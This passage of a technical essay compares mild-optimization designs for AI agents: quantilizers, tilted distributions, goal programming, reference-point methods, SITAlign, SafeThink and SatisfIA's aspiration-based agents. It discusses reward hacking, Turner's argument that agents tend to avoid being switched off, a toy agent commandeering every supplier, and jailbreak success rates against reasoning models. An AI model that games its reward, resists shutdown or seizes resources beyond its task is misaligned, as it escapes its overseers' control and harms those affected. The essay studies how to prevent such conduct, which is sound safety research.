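With many samples, soft best-of-n approaches a "tilted" distribution, proportional to $\gamma(a)\,e^{\lambda r(a)}$. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that many reinforcement learning methods for language models also aim for this distribution. It has no fixed cap on how much it can raise an option's probability relative to $\gamma(a)$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 per part, the tilted agent picks E with probability 0.12. If E delivered twice as many parts, that would rise to 0.95. A quantilizer's probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on how the options rank. Wang and colleagues limit reward hacking by calibrating the weight on each reward model using a small set of questions with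 known answers. A weight can turn negative if its reward model scores bad responses higher.

Yu and colleagues object that keeping the whole distribution close to the base model is too conservative, since it penalizes unusual responses whether or not they exploit a flaw. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A response whose features are predicted poorly is probably unfamiliar to the reward model, so they subtract a penalty from its score. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 samples. On the harder reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, while selecting by the penalty alone kept it at about 22%. These results are better than those of plain best-of-n, but the only guaranteed cap is still a factor of $n$, and an extreme response that looks typical gets no penalty.

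### Repeated choices

MIRI lists repeated games among the quantilizer's weaknesses. The 0.1-quantilizer commandeers every supplier in 1% of decisions. If it makes ten independent decisions, the chance that it does so at least once is

$$1-0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or 9.6%, compared with 1.0% for ten draws from the base distribution.

If the harms from separate decisions add up, the factor of ten still holds for the total, because it holds for each decision. It fails when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose suppliers can recover from being commandeered once but go bankrupt if it happens twice. Over ten decisions, they go bankrupt with probability 0.000045 under the base distribution and 0.0043 under the quantilizer, about 95 times as high. In the worst case, where only one particular sequence of ten choices does harm, the probability of that sequence can rise by a factor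 of $10^{10}$.

The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, ranking complete sequences of ten orders by their total expected parts and drawing once from the top 10%. Any hidden harm, including harm that depends on combinations of choices, is then at most ten times the base level. The agent still commandeers suppliers at least once in 10% of plans, but twice or more in only 0.045%. However, it has to commit to a plan in advance, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. If the agent made ten separate choices under the same overall cap, it would need a $q$ of about 0.79 for each, which yields 11.9 parts per order, hardly more than imitation's 11.3.

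Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work with agents that act over many steps. They compare how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action with how often a reference policy does. They assume that the visible reward has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy, and they maximize the true reward in the worst case. If $P$ is the visible reward, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent maximizes

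$$r\,E[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E[P]^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's visits depart from the reference policy's, giving the most weight to large ratios between the two. The correlation provides no information about anything the reference policy never visits, and the worst case there is unlimited, as it was for options with a base probability of zero.

The assumption about correlation can itself be dangerous when one rare option, such as E, dominates the rewards. E accounts for 99% of the variance in mean parts under the base distribution. If E is worse than the average choice, the correlation can be at most about 0.1. An agent that wrongly assumed 0.9 would infer that E must be excellent and choose it every time. A quantilizer would not make this inference because it assumes nothing about how utility and hidden costs are related.

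### Retargetability

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that agents with many different goals would still tend to seek power if they chose at random among acceptable options. He counts the goals that lead an agent to each choice. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off and three others if it stays on. The utilities of the four outcomes are 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order, which gives 24 possible utility functions. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 accepts only one outcome, so it lets itself be switched off under 6 of the functions and stays on under the other 18. With a threshold of 5, it accepts two outcomes and picks between them at random. It then stays on for certain under 12 functions and has an even chance of staying on under the other 12.

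Suppose the agent is more likely to be switched off under some utility function. If the utility of that outcome is swapped with the utility of one of the other three, the agent becomes as likely to choose the other outcome as it was to choose being switched off, because it responds only to utilities. There are three possible swaps, so each function that favours switching off has three counterparts that favour staying on. Turner calls a rule with this property retargetable, because changing the utility function redirects it to a different outcome. Turner and Tadepalli proved in 2022 that retargetability is sufficient for such tendencies across a wide range of decision rules, from optimal to random. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a designer is to write any particular utility function, and designers don't assign utilities to outcomes at random.

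Turner's result covers a quantilizer only if its base distribution is uniform, because swapping two outcomes' utilities doesn't swap their base probabilities. If the base distribution gives being switched off a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three outcomes 0.01, a 0.1-quantilizer is switched off at least 70% of the time under all 24 utility functions. But people might discard every run in which the agent lets itself be switched off, since those runs produce nothing useful, and run it again. That would leave only the other three outcomes, just as a threshold of 400 parts left only E. The base distribution therefore has to be safe among the useful plans, not just on average.

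Jobst Heitzig, of the SatisfIA project, accepted that the argument applies to satisficers and quantilizers that pick at random. He added two objections to them. Drawing from all acceptable policies may be computationally intractable when a task has many steps, and unsafe policies may not be rare enough for a random draw to avoid them. He prefers to choose among acceptable policies with explicit safety criteria.

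Turner had claimed more broadly that no rule based on expected utility escapes the problem. Heitzig saw no formal proof of this and wrongly suspected that it assumed a uniform draw. The swapping argument works equally well for a maximizer that never randomizes. Heitzig is right, however, that the argument doesn't cover his own designs. An agent that also considers side effects or how much power a plan would give it can treat two plans with the same expected utility differently, so swapping utilities no longer swaps its choices.

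## Targets on several criteria: goal programming and reference points

An agent can also set a separate target for side effects. Under the conjunctive rule, an option is acceptable only if it meets every target. Suppose the agent in the parts problem requires a mean of at least 10 parts and a side-effect score of at most 5. B's mean is too low and E's side-effect score is too high, so A, C and D are acceptable. If the agent also requires a 0.95 chance of getting 10 parts, D is no longer acceptable.

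E fails however many parts it delivers, because a surplus on one criterion can't make up for a miss on another. But the rule gives no answer when no option meets every target. For example, if the side-effect score can be at most 2, only B meets that limit, and its average of 9 parts misses the parts target.

### Goal programming

Operations researchers handle such cases with goal programming, which looks for the option that misses its targets by the least. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, trace it to a 1955 paper in which Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson devised a pay formula for executives at a division of General Electric. Ordinary regression couldn't satisfy the formula's required conditions, so they minimized the sum of the absolute errors subject to those conditions. Charnes and Cooper named the method in 1961. González-Pachón and Romero regard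 Simon's satisficing as its philosophical basis.

Let $f_i(x)$ be option $x$'s score on criterion $i$, and $t_i$ the target. Two deviation variables record the miss:

$$f_i(x) + n_i - p_i = t_i, \qquad n_i,\,p_i \geq 0$$

Here $n_i$ is the shortfall and $p_i$ the overshoot. If both were positive, subtracting the same amount from each would keep the equation true and lower any penalty on them, so the best solution needs only one of the two to be positive. These variables replace absolute values, which aren't linear, so a linear programming solver can handle the problem.

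The designer then penalizes the shortfall if more is better, the overshoot if less is better, and both if the target has to be hit exactly. With weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, the penalty on criterion $i$ is $d_i = \alpha_i n_i + \beta_i p_i$. The three classic forms combine these penalties differently.

$$\text{weighted:}\quad \min_x \sum_i d_i$$

$$\text{minimax:}\quad \min_x \max_i d_i$$

$$\text{lexicographic:}\quad \operatorname{lex\,min}_x\ (d_1, d_2, \dots)$$

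The lexicographic form minimizes the penalty on the most important goal, then uses each lower-priority goal in turn only to break the remaining ties. A priority level can hold several goals.

Suppose the job now requires a mean of 20 parts and a side-effect score of at most 2. No option meets both targets. The next table shows how far each option misses each target, as a percentage of that target.

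| Option | Shortfall in parts | Excess side effects | Sum | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | 43% | 50% | 93% | 50% |
| B, small order | 55% | 0% | 55% | 55% |
| C, checked order | 41% | 100% | 141% | 100% |
| D, long shot | 0% | 150% | 150% | 150% |
| E, commandeering every supplier | 0% | 4,400% | 4,400% | 4,400% |

The weighted form picks B, the minimax form picks A, and the lexicographic form picks D if parts come first.

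The weighted choice also depends on measuring deviations as percentages. Adding the raw deviations would make D the choice, with a total of 3 against 9.6 for A, because one point of side effects would then count as much as one part. Dividing by the target is a common way to put the goals on one scale, but it fails when a target is zero, and a target for side effects might well be zero.

The weighted form can select an option that misses one goal completely if the total is better, as B does with parts. The minimax form avoids one large miss, but the option it selects can have a poor total. A designer can mix the two by minimizing $(1-\lambda)\max_i d_i + \lambda \sum_i d_i$. In this example, the choice switches from A to B once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.12.

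Lexicographic programs often contain goals that have no effect on the solution. If side effects come first in the example, only B meets that target, so the target for parts doesn't affect the choice. González-Pachón and Romero report that in a check of more than twenty published applications, all but one had at least one redundant priority level, and more than a quarter of all the goals were redundant.

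### The objective behind the deviations

Suppose the only target is a mean of 10 parts. Minimizing the shortfall from it is the same as maximizing the capped average, $\min(E[x],10)$, which no utility function of outcomes reproduces. If the shortfall is computed for each outcome and then averaged, minimizing it maximizes the expected capped utility, $E[\min(x,10)]$.

With several criteria, if we count side effects as part of the outcome and average the penalties over outcomes, the weighted form maximizes the expected value of $-\sum_i d_i$, and the minimax form maximizes the expected value of $-\max_i d_i$. The designer fixes both functions before seeing the menu, so both are again transformed objectives.

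The lexicographic form minimizes a list of numbers in order of priority, rather than a single number. On a given menu, the weighted form picks the same option if the weight on the first target is large enough. Tripling the weight on the shortfall in parts raises B's total above 150%, so the weighted form then picks D too. But for any finite weight, there is another menu on which the weighted form picks an option that narrowly misses the first target because it does far better on the second. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, therefore defined each priority's weight to be larger than any multiple of the next one.

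With targets of 10 parts and a side-effect score of 5, this agent chooses C, even though it maximizes a transformed objective. C has the lowest average penalty at 2%, compared with 5% for A, 10% for B, 99% for D and about 1,700% for E. An agent with the same capped utility for parts but no goal for side effects took E. The side-effect goal explains the difference, but it covers only the damage that the score measures.

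### Penalizing overshoot

A one-sided goal gives the agent no reward for parts beyond the target, while an exact goal penalizes them. If the mean has to be exactly 10, the deviations are 1.4 for A, 1 for B, 1.76 for C, 10 for D and 489.5 for E. E is now by far the worst option, but the agent picks B, which fails to do the job, because B's shortfall of 1 is smaller than A's overshoot of 1.4. Charnes and Cooper allow separate weights for the two sides. If a missing part counts twice as much as a surplus one, the agent picks A.

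Goal programming can also use goal intervals, in which the penalty is lowest over a whole range. For example, a plan for the US Coast Guard set an interval of 20% to 40% for the percentage of oil transfers to monitor. An agent that acts over many steps can have such a range for each of several expected totals, or more generally a convex set of acceptable totals.

Penalizing overshoot removes the agent's incentive to end up with too many parts, but like Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, it can still take over every supplier and discard the extra parts.

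### Easy targets and wasted improvements

With the earlier one-sided targets of 10 for the mean and 5 for side effects, A, C and D have no unwanted deviation. A careless order that averages 10.5 parts with a side-effect score of 4 would have none either. It isn't Pareto-efficient, because the standard order delivers more parts and does less damage, but a program that minimizes only unwanted deviations may return either one.

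Andrzej Wierzbicki, who developed a rival method, considered this the basic defect of goal programming. Wierzbicki (1998) points out in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* that the optimization stops as soon as every target is met, because a distance can't fall below zero. Ogryczak (2001) formalizes the conflict in *On goal programming formulations of the reference point method*. Classical goal programming assumes that no set of scores is better than the targets themselves, while monotonicity requires that improving one criterion without worsening any other always makes an option strictly better. These can't both hold if an option can beat the targets.

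Setting targets out of reach can avoid this, but Wierzbicki objects that a method that accepts only unrealistic goals loses its intuitive appeal. Such targets also don't always suffice. Ogryczak notes that the minimax form can return inefficient options even when every target equals the best attainable value, because only the largest deviation counts. With the earlier targets of 20 and 2, an order averaging 10 parts with a side-effect score of 3 ties with the standard order because both have a largest deviation of 50%, although the standard order delivers more parts for the same damage.

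González-Pachón and Romero reply that the critics were "making a mountain out of a molehill", since small changes to the program guarantee efficiency. One change adds a final priority level that maximizes the total amount by which an option beats its targets. In the parts problem with targets of 10 and 5, these totals are 54% for A, 38% for C, 25% for the careless order and 100% for D. So the repaired program avoids the careless order but selects D, the long shot, which usually delivers nothing. If the targets include a 0.95 chance of success, it selects A instead.

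Whether inefficiency is a defect depends on what the list of criteria leaves out. Suppose the only criteria are the mean and the chance of getting 10 parts. E beats every other option on both, so it is the only efficient choice. An agent that must be efficient therefore has to commandeer every supplier, while plain goal programming with targets of 10 and 0.95 also accepts A and C. If the designer has forgotten a criterion, the indifference that the critics attacked allows the agent to make a moderate choice. González-Pachón and Romero mention a milder reason for tolerating inefficiency, which is that efficient solutions in engineering design can be very unstable, and a stable, inefficient one may be preferable.

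### Wierzbicki's reference points

Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, imagines a boss who sets aspiration levels for several objectives and a staff that works out detailed plans. If the levels are out of reach, the staff proposes plans that come as close as possible. If they are just attainable, it proposes a plan that matches them. If they can be exceeded, it keeps improving the plan. The boss can accept a plan or change the levels and ask again.

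An achievement function describes the staff's preferences. Score every criterion so that higher is better, and let $q_i$ be an option's score and $\bar q_i$ the aspiration level. A simple version is

$$s(q) = \min_i\,(q_i-\bar q_i) + \varepsilon\sum_i (q_i-\bar q_i)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The agent maximizes $s$. The first term is the margin on the worst criterion, which is negative if the option misses a target. The second term breaks ties between options with the same worst margin, so an inefficient option can never win.

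With targets of 10 and 5, and margins expressed as fractions of the target, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 gives these values:

| Option | Margin on parts | Margin on side effects | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.145 |
| B, small order | −0.10 | 0.60 | −0.095 |
| C, checked order | 0.176 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| D, long shot | 1.00 | 0 | 0.010 |
| E, commandeering every supplier | 48.95 | −17.00 | −16.68 |

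The agent takes C, which beats both targets by at least 17.6%, whereas goal programming was indifferent among A, C and D. The boss can also use the best achievement value to check whether the targets were realistic. Apart from a small error due to $\varepsilon$, the value is positive if some option beats all the targets, zero if the targets are just attainable and negative if they aren't attainable.

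The method can also select options that no fixed weights would select. Suppose an agent subtracts a fixed multiple of the side-effect score from the mean number of parts and maximizes the result. It picks B if the multiple is above about 5.57 and E if it is below. No multiple makes it pick A, C or D, although all three are efficient. An achievement function can select any of them if the boss sets the targets to that option's scores, because every other option then misses at least one target.

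The value of $\varepsilon$ determines how much a large surplus can compensate for a smaller worst margin. Losing one unit of the worst margin reduces $s$ by $1+\varepsilon$, while gaining a unit elsewhere adds $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore gives up a unit of the worst margin only if it gains more than $1+1/\varepsilon$ units elsewhere, or 101 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.55, the agent picks E, because the surplus of parts then outweighs a side-effect score 18 times the limit. Ogryczak describes a lexicographic version that prevents this by minimizing all the shortfalls before taking any surplus into account.

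Wierzbicki deliberately departs from Simon and calls the behaviour "quasi-satisficing". With one criterion, the function reduces to $(1+\varepsilon)(q-\bar q)$. The target only subtracts a constant, so the agent picks E for its mean number of parts, just as the plain maximizer does. With several criteria, the targets influence which efficient option the agent picks, but reaching them never makes it stop optimizing.

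This makes sense for a decision aid, since the boss still reads the plan and can reject it. An agent that carries out its own plans has no such check.

### Benefit against cost

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, object to aspiration levels because setting a good one requires first looking for the optimum. They instead compare each option's benefits with its own drawbacks.

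The agent spreads one unit of "selectability" over its options, according to how well each achieves the goal, and one unit of "rejectability", according to how much each consumes or puts at risk. If option $u$ gets $p_S(u)$ and $p_R(u)$, it is good enough when

$$p_S(u) \;\geq\; b\,p_R(u)$$

The number $b$, called boldness, sets how heavily an option's drawbacks count. If $b$ is at most 1, at least one option always passes. If none did, $p_S(u)$ would be less than $b\,p_R(u)$ for every option $u$, and summing these inequalities would give $1 < b$.

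The next table gives the ratio $p_S/p_R$ for two measures of benefit, the chance of getting 10 parts and the mean number of parts. The side-effect score is the cost in both cases. Each benefit and cost is divided by its total over the five options.

| Option | Ratio, benefit = chance of 10 or more | Ratio, benefit = mean number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | 11.2 | 0.72 |
| B, small order | 0 | 0.85 |
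| C, checked order | 8.7 | 0.55 |
| D, long shot | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| E, commandeering every supplier | 0.39 | 1.05 |

With $b$ at 1, A and C are good enough on the first measure. On the second, only E is.

The normalization makes each option's result depend on the rest of the menu, although Stirling and colleagues describe the comparison as intrinsic to each option. Because benefits and costs are divided by their totals, an option passes at $b=1$ if its benefit per unit of cost is at least the menu's total benefit divided by its total cost. E delivers so many parts that it raises this threshold above the ratio of every other option. If E is removed, A, B and D all pass on the second measure, even though nothing about them has changed.

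The rule maximizes over sets of options. The good-enough set has the largest total of $p_S(u)-b\,p_R(u)$ of any set, because it includes exactly the options for which this difference isn't negative. The rule doesn't select the best option within that set. Stirling and colleagues add a second condition, which removes any option that another beats on benefit or cost without being worse on the other criterion. They say the choice among the remaining options depends on "the disposition of the decision maker". An agent that then takes the acceptable option with the highest benefit can still be quite extreme, especially if $b$ is low.

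### Language models with thresholds

Developers of language models also have several criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and usually score each with a separate reward model. They often maximize a weighted sum of the scores. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues propose maximizing one score and requiring only that the others reach a threshold. Their method, SITAlign, works while the model generates text and needs no retraining.

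With one threshold, the problem has the form

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\gamma) \quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi[r_2]\geq t$$

Here $r_1$ is the main reward, $r_2$ the secondary one, and $\gamma$ the base model's distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution $\pi$ departs from it. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \gamma(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(a)+\mu\,r_2(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

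where the multiplier $\mu$ is just large enough to meet the threshold, and zero if the threshold is met anyway. The satisficer is again maximizing a weighted sum, but the threshold sets the weight, and the weight changes with the prompt and the text so far.

The agent still maximizes helpfulness, and only the KL penalty limits this. Once harmlessness reaches its threshold, the agent has no reason to increase it further and will give up any surplus for more helpfulness.

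In the parts problem, let $r_1$ be the mean number of parts, require an average side-effect score of at most 5, and set $\beta$ to 100. Without the threshold, the agent picks E 12% of the time, like the earlier tilted agent. With the threshold, $\mu$ is about 1.9 parts per point of side effects, and the agent still picks E 2.5% of the time, 25 times as often as a person would. The threshold applies to an average, so the low scores of A and B offset an occasional E. Under the conjunctive rule, which tests each option separately, E would never be acceptable.

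To justify using a threshold, Chehade and colleagues scored a model's responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 rated over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or more as harmless, so they argue there is little to gain from a much higher score. In the main experiment, they set the threshold so that GPT-4 would rate the responses at least as harmless as the base model's in half of the comparisons. SITAlign then beat a leading weighted-sum method by 22.3% on helpfulness, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred a response to the base model's or called it a tie. SITAlign scored lower than that method on harmlessness. Raising its threshold made responses somewhat more harmless and less helpful, until harmlessness levelled off.

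The designers chose this trade, so it isn't evidence that the thresholded model is better overall. The same kind of judge was also used in both setting the threshold and scoring the results. In practice, SITAlign considers ten candidate tokens at each step and estimates $\mu$ with a quick approximation, so a response can still miss the threshold.

Chehade and colleagues leave open whether thresholds reduce reward hacking. A harmlessness threshold should reduce the pressure to exploit errors in the harmlessness model, since scores above the threshold bring no benefit. But the helpfulness model has no similar protection, and Huang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate reward model limits how much any such method can improve true quality. Maximizing helpfulness may also favour harmful responses that the harmlessness model has overrated, because they pass the threshold.

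SafeThink, which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, minimizes departure from the base model while requiring the next step of reasoning to be safe with at least a given probability. It doesn't maximize a reward.

In the parts problem, an option is safe if it meets the targets of 10 and 5, and a safe option must be chosen with probability 0.95. The safe options are A, C and D, which people already choose 71% of the time. The distribution closest to people's choices that meets this requirement makes each safe option 1.34 times as likely, even though D has a higher mean than A. It reduces E's probability from 0.001 to about 0.0002.

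The real system is simpler. A safety model scores each reasoning step, and if a score is below the threshold, SafeThink discards the step, inserts the words "Wait, think safely" and has the reasoning model generate a new one. Ghosal and colleagues tested it on six models that reason about images and text, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For one model, the share of successful attacks on one benchmark fell from 63.33% to 5.74%. For another, on a different benchmark, it fell from 69.07% to 5.65%. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

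Sampling alone didn't work. On one benchmark, even the safest of 20 candidate steps from the unassisted model stayed below the threshold, while two samples were enough once the phrase was included. An agent that draws from its base distribution until something passes would have needed a very large number of draws.

Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 held-out examples from the same four benchmarks, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of attacks.

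## Keeping expected totals within a target range over many steps

Most of the rules so far concern a single choice, or the same choice repeated. In a task with several stages, an early action can put the target out of reach or leave only drastic ways of hitting it. For such tasks, Dima and colleagues designed an agent that keeps the expected totals of several criteria inside a region its user chooses, without maximizing any of them.

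### Totals in a Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process, an agent takes an action at each step, and the world moves from its current state to a new one with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The standard model also includes a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Dima and colleagues replace the reward with $d$ metrics, such as the number of apples in the house and the money spent. A metric's total is the sum of its changes over all steps. The user specifies a convex set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration. (A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its points.) The design doesn't assume that more of a metric is better. For example, a user might want ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most ten euros in total.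 If $a$ and $o$ are the numbers of apples and oranges and $c$ is the cost in euros, the aspiration is the set of triples with $o + a = 10$ and $c \leq 10$.

A metric can also be 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected total is then the probability of the event, so an aspiration can require a good event to have a probability of at least 0.95 and a bad one a probability of at most 0.01.

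### A shopping trip in two steps

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* illustrates the one-criterion case with a household robot that goes out to buy apples. The robot can walk to the market, take a bus that gets there before closing time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The household wants between 2 and 3 apples on average.

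The agent first works backward from the end to find what it can achieve. At the market, it can reach any average from 3 to 6 apples by randomizing between one pack and two. Each action at home then has a feasible range too.

| Action at home | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The ends of these ranges come from two reference policies, one that gets as few apples as possible and one that gets as many as possible.

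Next the agent picks an action by any procedure its designer likes. Suppose it picks walking. The target range [2, 3] doesn't fit into walking's feasible range, so the agent shifts it up to [3, 4], the nearest position that does. Since that would be too many apples, it also needs a counteracting action, such as staying at home. If it walks with probability $p$ and stays otherwise, its average will be between $3p$ and $4p$, both of which must lie between 2 and 3. The agent uses the largest $p$ that works, which is 3/4.

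If it walks, it arrives at the market with the target [3, 4] and repeats the procedure. If it freely picks two packs, it has to mix that option with buying one pack, so it buys two with probability 1/3 and averages 4 apples. The whole trip averages 3/4 × 4 = 3 apples. If it freely picks one pack, it doesn't need to mix, and the trip averages 2.25 apples.

Taking the bus needs no counteracting action, because its feasible range, [2, 4], already contains the target, [2, 3]. The agent adjusts the target after it sees whether the bus was on time. The centre of the target, 2.5, lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the agent reaches the market, where the feasible range is [3, 6], it centres its new target a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. If the bus is late, the agent gets nothing. The expected total is therefore 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, the centre of the original target.

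The agent could also rescale its target in this way before every action, but *Aspiration-based designs 2* points out that this makes the result needlessly variable. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants one in total. With rescaling, it tosses a coin each day, so half the time it ends up with either none or two. If it moves the target only when it has to, it always gets one.

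### More than one criterion

With several criteria, the feasible expected totals from a state form a convex region, because the agent can always randomize between two policies. This region can have very many corners, so Dima and colleagues work with a simplex inside it. For $d$ criteria, the simplex has $d+1$ corners, so it is a segment for one criterion, a triangle for two and a tetrahedron for three. Each of its corners is the vector of expected totals of one reference policy. Dima and colleagues prove that every corner of the full region belongs to a policy that never randomizes, so for any feasible target there are $d+1$ such policies whose simplex overlaps it.

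With two criteria, the current state has a triangle and the target is a polygon that overlaps it. Each action has its own triangle, showing what the three reference policies would achieve after that action. The agent picks one action freely and one in the direction of each corner of the state's triangle. For each of these four actions, it moves a copy of the polygon into the action's triangle, shrinking the copy if it doesn't fit. It then uses a linear program to give the freely chosen action as much probability as possible while keeping the weighted average of the copies within the original polygon. Suitable probabilities always exist because the corners surround the target, so the shifts towards them can cancel out.

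The agent draws an action and remembers its polygon. When it sees the next state, it moves the polygon's centre to the matching point of the new triangle and shrinks the polygon again if necessary.

Shrinking the target gives the agent more freedom now but less later. If the shopping agent halves the width of its target before shifting it, the range for walking is [3, 3.5] instead of [3, 4], and the agent can walk with probability 6/7 instead of 3/4. Dima and colleagues suggest a schedule that uses up this freedom evenly and ends with a single point at the last step. In a supplement, they consider cutting off the parts of the target that lie outside the triangle. This keeps the targets larger but can add new edges at every step, so they expect it to take more computation.

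### The guarantee

If the initial target overlaps the simplex and the agent's model is correct, the expected totals end up in the target however the agent makes its free choices. The proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose the agent can fulfil any feasible target with $n$ steps left. With $n+1$ steps left, it draws an action from a mixture whose targets average out to something within the current target. The next state is random, and the new targets, added to the changes in the totals during that step, average out to something within the action's target. By assumption, the agent fulfils each new target, so its expected totals fall within the current one.

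The assumptions are strong. The environment must be finite, and the agent must always know which state it is in and never return to an earlier one (including the time in the state ensures this). The agent also needs the correct probabilities. If the bus actually has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, an agent aiming for 2.5 apples gets 1.875 on average, which is outside the range.

The method needs little computation for a planning method. Preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Each decision then takes time proportional to the number of actions and, for a simplex-shaped target, at most to $d^4$, where $d$ is the number of criteria. Doubling the number of criteria can therefore multiply the decision time by 16. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in simulations with up to eight criteria their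 search needed fewer than $2d+1$ attempts on average.

### Between 10 and 12 parts

In the parts problem, options A and C each meet an aspiration of 10 to 12 parts on average. The other three options can meet it only when combined with another option.

| Freely chosen option | Counteracting option | Probability of the free choice | Mean number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard order | none | 1 | 11.4 |
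| B, small order | A | 0.58 | 10 |
| B, small order | E | 0.998 | 10 |
| C, checked order | none | 1 | 11.76 |
| D, long shot | B | 0.27 | 12 |
| E, commandeering every supplier | B | 0.006 | 12 |

A mixture of B and E has an acceptable mean if the probability of E is between about 0.002 and 0.006. An agent that uses such a mixture gets only 9 parts, too few for the job, more than 99% of the time, and commandeers every supplier the rest of the time. Adding a target for the average side-effect score doesn't rule this out, because when E has a probability of 0.006, the average score is 2.5, lower than the standard order's 3.

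*Aspiration-based designs 2* makes the same point with a climate example. An agent that has to restore the pre-industrial global temperature on average could randomize between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA gives "between zero and two degrees warming" as an example of a safe kind of goal for a climate-managing AI, but it is safe only if the temperature itself, and not just its average, has to stay in that range. A user can add conditions on the whole distribution. For the apple shopper, *Aspiration-based designs 2* suggests requiring that the 5% quantile of the number of surviving humans be at least 8 billion.

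The upper bound on the mean limits optimization pressure in a one-step problem. No option averages less than 9 parts, so the agent can choose an option that averages $M$ parts with probability at most $3/(M-9)$, and this limit falls as $M$ rises. If the agent draws both the free choice and the counteracting option uniformly, it picks E with probability 0.0013. A person would pick E with probability 0.001, and a uniform draw from the options above a threshold of 10 would pick it with probability 0.25.

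This protection can vanish with more steps. If the agent can throw parts away after they arrive, commandeering every supplier can lead to any average from 0 to 499.5 parts. That range contains the whole target, so the algorithm can freely choose to commandeer every supplier and do so with certainty. An extreme target also removes the protection. To average between 400 and 450 parts, the agent has to choose E at least 79% of the time.

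### Criteria for the free choice

So the design's safety depends largely on how the agent makes its free choices. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria, and the three below address different problems.

A criterion that prefers low variance in the total heavily penalizes mixing B and E. The standard deviation is about 38 parts when E has a probability of 0.006, compared with 2.6 for the standard order. But, as with the doubly bounded satisficer, this criterion favours an agent that commandeers every supplier and discards the surplus.

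Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is the highest entropy, or unpredictability, that any policy could give to the sequence of future states. The agent can compute it backwards from

$$H(s) = \log \sum_a e^{H(s,a)}$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the entropy of the next state after action $a$ plus the average potential of the states it can lead to. If the agent can choose among $N$ different futures and chance plays no part, the potential is $\log N$. Suppose that after a standard order the agent can only keep the parts or return them, while after commandeering ten suppliers it can send each one's output to either of two places. The potential is then $\ln 2$, or 0.7, in the first case and $\ln 1024$, or 6.9, in the second. Throwing the surplus away later doesn't change this, because the agent still passed through a state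 in which it controlled every supplier.

The third criterion is closeness to a default policy. If this criterion is the only penalty in the earlier formula, $e^{-\beta g}$, and $\beta$ is 1, the agent draws from the base distribution. In the one-step problem, it would then pick E about 7 times in a million. If the agent can discard parts, it discards them at least as often as a person would.

Minimizing a safety measure outright can easily backfire, and Dima and colleagues advise against it. Suppose an agent has to pick 14 apples in seven days and can pick at most six a day. To avoid extreme actions, each day it picks the fewest apples that keep 14 within reach. It then picks none for four days, two on the fifth, and six on each of the last two, although two a day would have been enough. The rule fails because the agent considers only one step ahead. Criteria that account for later steps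 avoid this particular mistake, but computing some of them requires the agent to predict its own later choices.

Dima and colleagues also argue for randomizing because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. But Heitzig's own objection to satisficers and quantilizers is that unsafe policies may not be rare enough for a random draw to avoid them. The two arguments are compatible only if the safety criteria have already made unsafe actions improbable.

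### Satisficers and quantilizers compared

SatisfIA calls its approach "fundamentally different" from satisficing. It says a satisficer still has an objective function for which more is better, but stops before the maximum. When the goal is to keep a temperature or body weight within a range, neither higher nor lower is always better.

I think the upper bound matters more than the interpretation. As Dima and colleagues acknowledge, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer if the upper end of its range is the highest feasible average. However, it may not remain one. Suppose the shopping agent has to get at least 2 apples on average, so its range is [2, 6]. If it takes the bus, the range shrinks to [2, 4], and when it reaches the market its target is [3.5, 5.5]. It can then no longer buy two packs for certain, although a maximizer would and an ordinary satisficer could.

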